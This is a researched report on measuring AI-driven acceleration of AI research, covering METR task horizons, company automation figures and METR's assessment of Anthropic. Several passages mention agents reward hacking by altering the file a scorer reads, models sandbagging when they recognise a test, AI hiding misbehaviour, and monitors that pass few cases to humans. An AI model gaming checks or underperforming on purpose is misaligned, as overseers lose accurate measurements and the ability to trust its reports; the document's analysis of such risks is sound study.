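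On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. It extends the time-horizon chart with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is 1.7 doublings above 12 hours, so at 129 days per doubling the horizon would have reached it in September 2026. The new reading is therefore close to the earlier trend.

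METR also added open-ended tasks whose answers a program cannot easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

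These results are particularly relevant to takeoff because designing a useful evaluation takes research taste as well as coding. One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Developers can easily apply it to coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

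Measurements also arrive late and miss some models altogether. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and its chart covers only public models. As of May 2026, the chart had no measurement for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A company could therefore be using a much stronger model in its own research before that model appears on the chart.

### Errors in the yardstick

Estimates of how long tasks take people are less precise than the chart makes them look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3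 in either direction. At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts any forecast date by about five months.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could have happened if, for example, METR had its best people attempt the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

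A second problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with task length. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially. But the early part of the growth since 2023 was within this easy range, so a straight line on METR's chart need not mean that ability improved at a steady rate.

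Agents can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. For example, an agent might change the file that the scorer reads. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has several people review them, and corrects the scores. It has removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any hacks it misses make the measured horizon too long. A model could also make it too short by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly, and METR has improved its monitoring to catch this.

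### Clean tests and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear criterion for success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or limited resources, and found that among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, agents had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of these tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least for tasks that a program can score. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

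Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons vary even within software. Cotra points out that agents with a measured horizon of about 12 hours have built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

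Companies' own records give much shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (inference). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

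Part of this gap may arise because a task's length depends on who is timed. In Kwa and colleagues' tests on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire two hours. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their own experts take, a task that takes an expert 12 minutes might take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. That would explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

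Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. With β at 0.86, this alone would cut the 80 per cent horizon by more than half.

Still, a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't necessarily mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The explanation about newcomers' time doesn't help much here, because a company automating its research has to replace people who already know the project.

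### From longer tasks to takeoff speed

Forecasting automated research from a horizon requires deciding how long a horizon is enough, and there is no agreed threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI gave no task length for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues also give none for their main milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers. They shortened their forecasts in November because of estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research, not because of a new horizon.

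Timeline forecasts depend heavily on the choice of threshold. If two forecasters agree that the horizon doubles every 129 days, but one thinks automated research requires a horizon of 100 hours and the other 10,000, their forecasts differ by 6.6 doublings, or more than two years. Resolving that disagreement would not settle how fast takeoff will be, because a steady trend up to the threshold is compatible with a fast or a slow takeoff.

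A faster trend would be more informative if AI were causing the acceleration, as a software feedback loop should. But the doubling time can also fall for other reasons, for example because the suite has new tasks or because labs use more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports speed-ups mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. METR also found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, so the faster growth that began before then is unlikely to have come from AI doing the research.

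Some forecasters expect a super-exponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,290 days, about three and a half years, so the horizon becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because it could do a task of any length that people can do. A horizon that rose to infinity could therefore mean only that AI had reached human level, and not necessarily that a fast takeoff was under way. When METR compared curves using models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the super-exponential curve it tried.

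Cotra gives a more practical reason why the curve might bend upwards. A one-hour job, such as finding a single bug, is hard to split between people, but a project that takes years is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage large projects by dividing them among the others. The horizon might then jump from weeks to years without any agent becoming much more capable. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested that the calendar time a large team would need is a better measure of difficulty than one person's working time.

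Task length also stops being a useful measure at the point where takeoff starts. A task has a length only if some person can finish it, so the horizon can't distinguish an AI that matches the best researchers from one that is far beyond them. And an AI could have a horizon of months on well-specified programming while people still chose every experiment, so its progress would depend on how quickly they could choose. A longer horizon on METR's software tasks is therefore mainly a reason to bring forward the date by which safety work must be ready. If METR's researchers began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, that would be better evidence about whether AI research could soon continue without people.

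## How much of AI research is already done by AI?

AI research automation is the share of AI research and development that AI does instead of people. Unlike task horizons, which describe how well AI does on tests, it depends on what happens inside companies, and outsiders know only what the companies tell them. By September 2026 AI was doing much of the research labour at OpenAI and Anthropic, especially the coding, but people still set priorities and often had to step in. The companies' figures are good evidence that they use AI heavily but weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because most of the figures would look much the same early in a fast or a slow takeoff.

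*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, describes two camps among the experts with strong views. One expected AI research to become highly automated quickly, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. To tell such paths apart, the report proposes tracking general AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of automation inside AI companies. The signs from inside companies are the most direct evidence and the hardest to get. In January 2026 they came almost entirely from what companies chose to publish, and the first frontier AI transparency laws did not focus on them.

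### A list of research tasks

Toner and colleagues distinguish the work of research engineers from that of research scientists. Engineers typically write code, fix bugs and monitor experiments, while scientists form hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. AI has helped most with the engineering, so a company could automate most of that work and still depend on a few dozen people to decide what to try.

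Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down much further. It imitates O\*NET, a database that economists use to track automation, which describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher is too vague to be useful here, since its first task is roughly to solve problems that involve computers. Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task by how much current AI automates it:

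| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous, with little or no human involvement |

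Epoch AI admits that these ratings are quite subjective. It is also unclear which tasks AI would have to take over before its progress sped up sharply. Some tasks might disappear. For example, AIs doing research may not need to write each other memos. AI could also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list based on today's jobs would not capture that change.

### Measures that lead and measures that lag

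In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The measures cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the research. The paper describes only tests of AI's ability to do research as leading indicators. The other timings in this table are judgements.

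| Source of data | What it would measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks, alone and against people and mixed teams | Leads automation |
| Experiments | Misbehaviour in tests, and whether oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Can give early warning of weak oversight |
| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Lags |
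| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI use and productivity, and AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Moves with automation |
| Operational data | How researchers spend their time, defects in AI's work, and AI's attempts to subvert real research | Moves with automation |
| Organisational data | What AI may do without approval, how the company uses its compute, and computing's share of research spending | Mostly moves with automation |
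| Organisational data | Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Probably lags, because companies change their staffing slowly |

A leading indicator gives more time to act but is harder to interpret. One such indicator is the benchmark CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is only a first step towards original research, and Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

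Faster progress in capabilities is a lagging indicator. METR (2026) pointed out in July that people can see it only after a finished model has those capabilities. To work out how much of the progress came from AI's research, they must also estimate what human research and extra training compute contributed.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together because no single one is reliable enough. Computing's share of research spending might rise because AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. If the number of researchers also fell while output kept growing, automation would be the more likely explanation. And if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, the company would have reason to strengthen its oversight.

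They also urge companies to compare how quickly AI is automating safety research and capability research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 100 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and AI makes the first group three times as productive and the second one and a half times. The company then has the equivalent of 300 capability researchers and 15 safety researchers. The ratio has gone from ten to one to twenty to one, and the company would have to double its safety staff to restore it. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap, which is that progress in safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may hide misbehaviour. This comparison would be more useful for deciding where to put safety effort than another estimate of how much code AI writes.

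### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours that people work, with many agents running at once. The ratio measures running time, so it doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a breakthrough. But agents are usually faster than people at the tasks they can do, so an hour of useful agent time may replace several human hours.

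OpenAI's spending figures have the same weakness. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and found that every category had grown since January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have since grown notably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output, but this may understate AI's part in planning, since choosing between two experiments can take one sentence while the code for either takes thousands of lines.

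OpenAI also found signs of automation in what staff were doing less. They were posting fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This evidence is modest, but it doesn't depend on people's estimates of their own productivity.

The record number of experiments per researcher is harder to interpret because OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. People intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is better evidence of how far the agents can work alone. That figure covers about six months, excludes tasks whose outcome OpenAI couldn't establish, and relies on an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded. The success rate generally rose between January and July, so the next sign to watch for is a fall in how often people intervene.

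In September, Anthropic began publishing its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's main figure, which is that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervises and approves the work.

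The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them under 542 headings at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was at level 5. In February, Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work.

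Part of the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months could come from the cutoff between "collaborates" and "leads". If AI's real contribution to a quarter of the tasks grew from 3.4 to 3.6 on the scale, and the grader rounded to the nearest whole number, all of those tasks would move from "collaborates" to "leads". Claude might also overrate its own work. Written records could bias the ratings too, because they include everything an agent does but leave out conversations at a whiteboard. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its figures, which would help most if they rated a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

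Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, we cannot infer from it how much faster the research goes. If the tasks AI leads had taken 26 per cent of the working time and AI now did them instantly, research would go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. If AI instead doubled the speed of 90 per cent of the work, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. AI can therefore speed up research more at a company where it leads almost none of the work than at one where it leads a quarter.

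Anthropic has already met this limit in its coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up another part.

Anthropic relies heavily on automation to oversee its agents. IT之家 gives the company's figures for August, when the agents made more than a billion decisions and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent went to human reviewers. People therefore see very little of the work directly, so a mistake in how the monitors choose those 50 cases could have serious consequences. The figures don't establish whether the monitors missed anything.

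Some evidence also comes from outside the companies, in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In April, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this kind of research, and METR considered the agents' contributions relatively shallow so far. In July, METR also warned that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

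### What developers believe and what trials find

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19 per cent figure is too. The trial is still the best reason to be wary of people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, because the developers were wrong even about whether it had helped.

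By February 2026 METR had new data on how AI affects developers' speed, but the data had a selection problem. Some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would show a time saving of 25 per cent. If the developer held back the five tasks where AI helps, the trial would show no saving. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it could not measure the gain reliably.

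This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. A company could require its staff to take part, but it would lose a lot of work if AI made them several times as productive. Trials could therefore be hardest to run when the uplift is large, which is when planners most need to know it.

Surveys are much easier to run. gentic.news reports a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Staff may have given work they would not have done without AI, such as an extra chart or a small internal tool, as much weight as their main work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing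 of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Surveys are more useful for comparisons. If everyone overestimates their uplift by about the same factor, the ratio of safety researchers' answers to capability researchers' answers is still roughly right. Repeating the same questions every few months could also reveal a trend, provided that people's optimism doesn't change in the meantime.

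### From lines of code to research uplift

Companies can count code exactly, but they can't calculate research uplift from code alone. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That can't mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other.

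Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of task horizons, argues that the increase still implies a large uplift, even if AI gave no help with anything except coding. The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

uplift = (growth in code output)ᵃ × (growth in other output)¹⁻ᵃ

Here *a* is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If it was one half, and only code output grew, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula accounts for each extra line of code being worth less when ideas and experiments don't grow as fast.

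The estimated uplift changes little even if code and other work are much harder to substitute for one another than the formula assumes. In that case, researchers would spend less time on coding and more on everything else. In one version of the model, AI makes coding 23 times as fast, researchers cut their coding from half of their time to 17 per cent, and code output still rises eightfold, giving an uplift of about 2.7. In another version, where code is easier to substitute for other work, coding becomes almost six times as fast and takes up 70 per cent of their time, giving an uplift of about 2.9. The two results are close because the eightfold increase already reflects how researchers chose to divide their time.

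Objections to the data are stronger. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' code was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Much of the extra code may also do things that hardly advance research. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is worthless, the real increase in code is about 2.7-fold and the uplift about 1.6. The result also depends on *a*. If researchers used to spend only a quarter of their time coding, even a true eightfold increase gives an uplift of 1.7.

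The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They might write more code because it has become more enjoyable, or because managers can easily count it. Kwa accepts that each of these problems could be real but thinks they would have to be very large to bring uplift below two, and suggests a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. The example shows that two moderate errors are enough to bring uplift below two, so the eightfold increase is better evidence that uplift is substantial than that it exceeds any particular number.

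In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This is consistent with Kwa's estimate. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers can become more than twice as productive while the company's pace of progress less than doubles.

### Signs of a fast takeoff

Agent running time, spending on AI and the share of code that AI writes mainly measure how much AI is used. Both of CSET's camps would expect all three to rise for a while. The camps disagree about whether some human work will remain a bottleneck, so the most useful measures track the work that is hardest for AI.

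The reason is the same arithmetic that limits the gain from faster coding. If AI instantly did half of the work, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, unless a shortage of computing power or something else held it back. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies the speed by as much as going from zero to 90. An average such as Anthropic's index could be near its maximum while a few tasks still held research back, then rise only slightly as AI took over those tasks and research sped up. Anthropic would give planners a better warning by publishing the ratings of the ten least automated tasks along with the average.

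Choosing what to do next is probably among those tasks. gentic.news describes an Anthropic test in which AI and people each picked the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is more worrying than any count of AI-written code, because it suggests that AI is gaining some research taste. But picking the next step in a session is easier than choosing a direction for the next six months. If models also began to make better long-term choices than people, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger.

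Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research projects to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. The results would show fairly directly which of Cotra's three milestones (adequacy, parity or supremacy) AI had reached. The projects would need to last weeks and involve choosing experiments and interpreting failures, so short coding tasks would not be enough. This would make the test expensive, but it would still cost very little compared with what the companies spend on research.

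A large and sustained fall in the compute needed for a given result would be strong evidence that automation was speeding up progress, especially if the number of researchers and their computing power had not grown much, but this evidence would arrive late. Planners also shouldn't wait for AI to reach level 5 in all areas, since METR faulted Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

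For now, outsiders can't run most of these checks. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but even METR saw several plausible interpretations of much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Funders and governments could ask for narrower facts that are less useful to competitors, such as how often people have to intervene when AI works on week-long tasks and whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other AI research.

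## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

The pace of progress is how fast overall AI capability improves, compared with an earlier period. A company could hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models any faster, for example because its researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own research. METR's estimate is the best public evidence so far that a software feedback loop has begun to matter, but it covers one company and mainly tasks with answers that are easy to check.

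### How a capability index works

A capability index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score, so that even strong models still fail some of the tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI sets it out for a mathematics index that it scaled to match the ECI. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

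*P*(correct) = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to task lengths, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of θ, *a* and *b* that best match all the recorded answers at once.

If a question has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 gets it right 27 per cent of the time, and a model with an ability of 150 gets it right 73 per cent of the time. On an easier question, with a difficulty of 110, the figures are 88 and 98 per cent, so that question does little to distinguish the models. Models that never took the same test can still be scored on the same scale, as long as enough other models took both tests. The ECI applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Anthropic has its own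 version, the AECI, which it also uses to score models it hasn't released.

The size of a point on such a scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The statistical model's assumptions determine whether going from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as going from 140 to 150, so changing those assumptions can remove a bend in the trend or create one.

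A company that used to gain 15 points a year on the index and now gains 28.5 has accelerated 1.9-fold. But a single leap can also cause a bend in the trend. If one unusually large training run adds 10 points to the usual 15, that year's gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the old rate, and the next year's gain might be 15 again. Scores from several later models are needed to distinguish a leap from a steeper trend.

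Growth in the ECI has sped up before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. For the ECI, METR's task horizons and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

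Several other curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, when AI could contribute little to research, so the acceleration on the other measures probably came from a new way of training and running models.

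### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test them itself, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

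The assessment produced several figures, which measure different things:

| Acceleration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
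| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would leave almost no speedup to explain, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in three.

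METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, its recent gains look bigger than they were, and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. If other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, including those models distorts the comparison, and 1.9 may be closer.

METR's overall estimate of about two therefore needs support from other evidence, most of which is secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the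 redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. There are some reasons to do so. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team read one into ambiguous data. However, the team was not unanimous, and METR needs companies' goodwill to carry out more assessments like this one. METR acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised the redactions.

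Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April, it estimated that AI was speeding up research by well under a factor of two. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

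The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold at about a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

It is also unclear how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A doubled pace of AI progress makes the split more important. If models now gain two years' worth of capability in one year, a three-year safety project will finish after models have gained six years' worth at the old pace, unless AI speeds up the project too.

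### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the other 20 per cent would have brought it to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old rate, it would have reached about 1.06 times without AI.

The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believed that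 causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores earlier in 2026. One was that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and had caught up. A company that is behind can make quick gains by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but the gains shrink as it reaches the front. Todd also noted that a single model has little effect on the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic's later models count somewhat against the catch-up explanation, because they made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

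A bigger training run could also have explained the acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months, so the jump in size would have brought later progress forward without changing the trend. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which largely rules out this explanation. Faster growth in the compute used for experiments, a separate input, could still have helped.

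Todd's third suggestion, which is harder to dismiss, is that AI might be learning general skills for working through long tasks. This would raise its scores on many benchmarks at once and keep raising them. Progress would then speed up because of what people had chosen to train, much as it did when reasoning models arrived, even if AI did none of the research. The AECI data can't distinguish this from a feedback loop, since both produce a lasting bend, but the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted might.

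Todd's last explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough for the company to progress three times as fast. Todd did not think this was happening at the time. METR's assessment is a reason to take the explanation more seriously now, but only as a claim about AI helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that it might soon.

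A doubled pace requires researchers to be much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. Capability grows with effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Let *g* be the overall acceleration and *s* the share of earlier progress that came from training compute. Then

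acceleration of algorithms = (*g* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If the overall pace doubles, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before when *s* is one third, and three times as fast when *s* is one half. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments have equal weight in the kind of formula Kwa used for code, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold acceleration then requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift needed by October was around tenfold, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

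In informal polls that month, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR gave the results little weight because people had hardly thought about their answers. On Cotra's assumptions, a twelvefold speedup in staff's own work is consistent with a doubled pace of progress.

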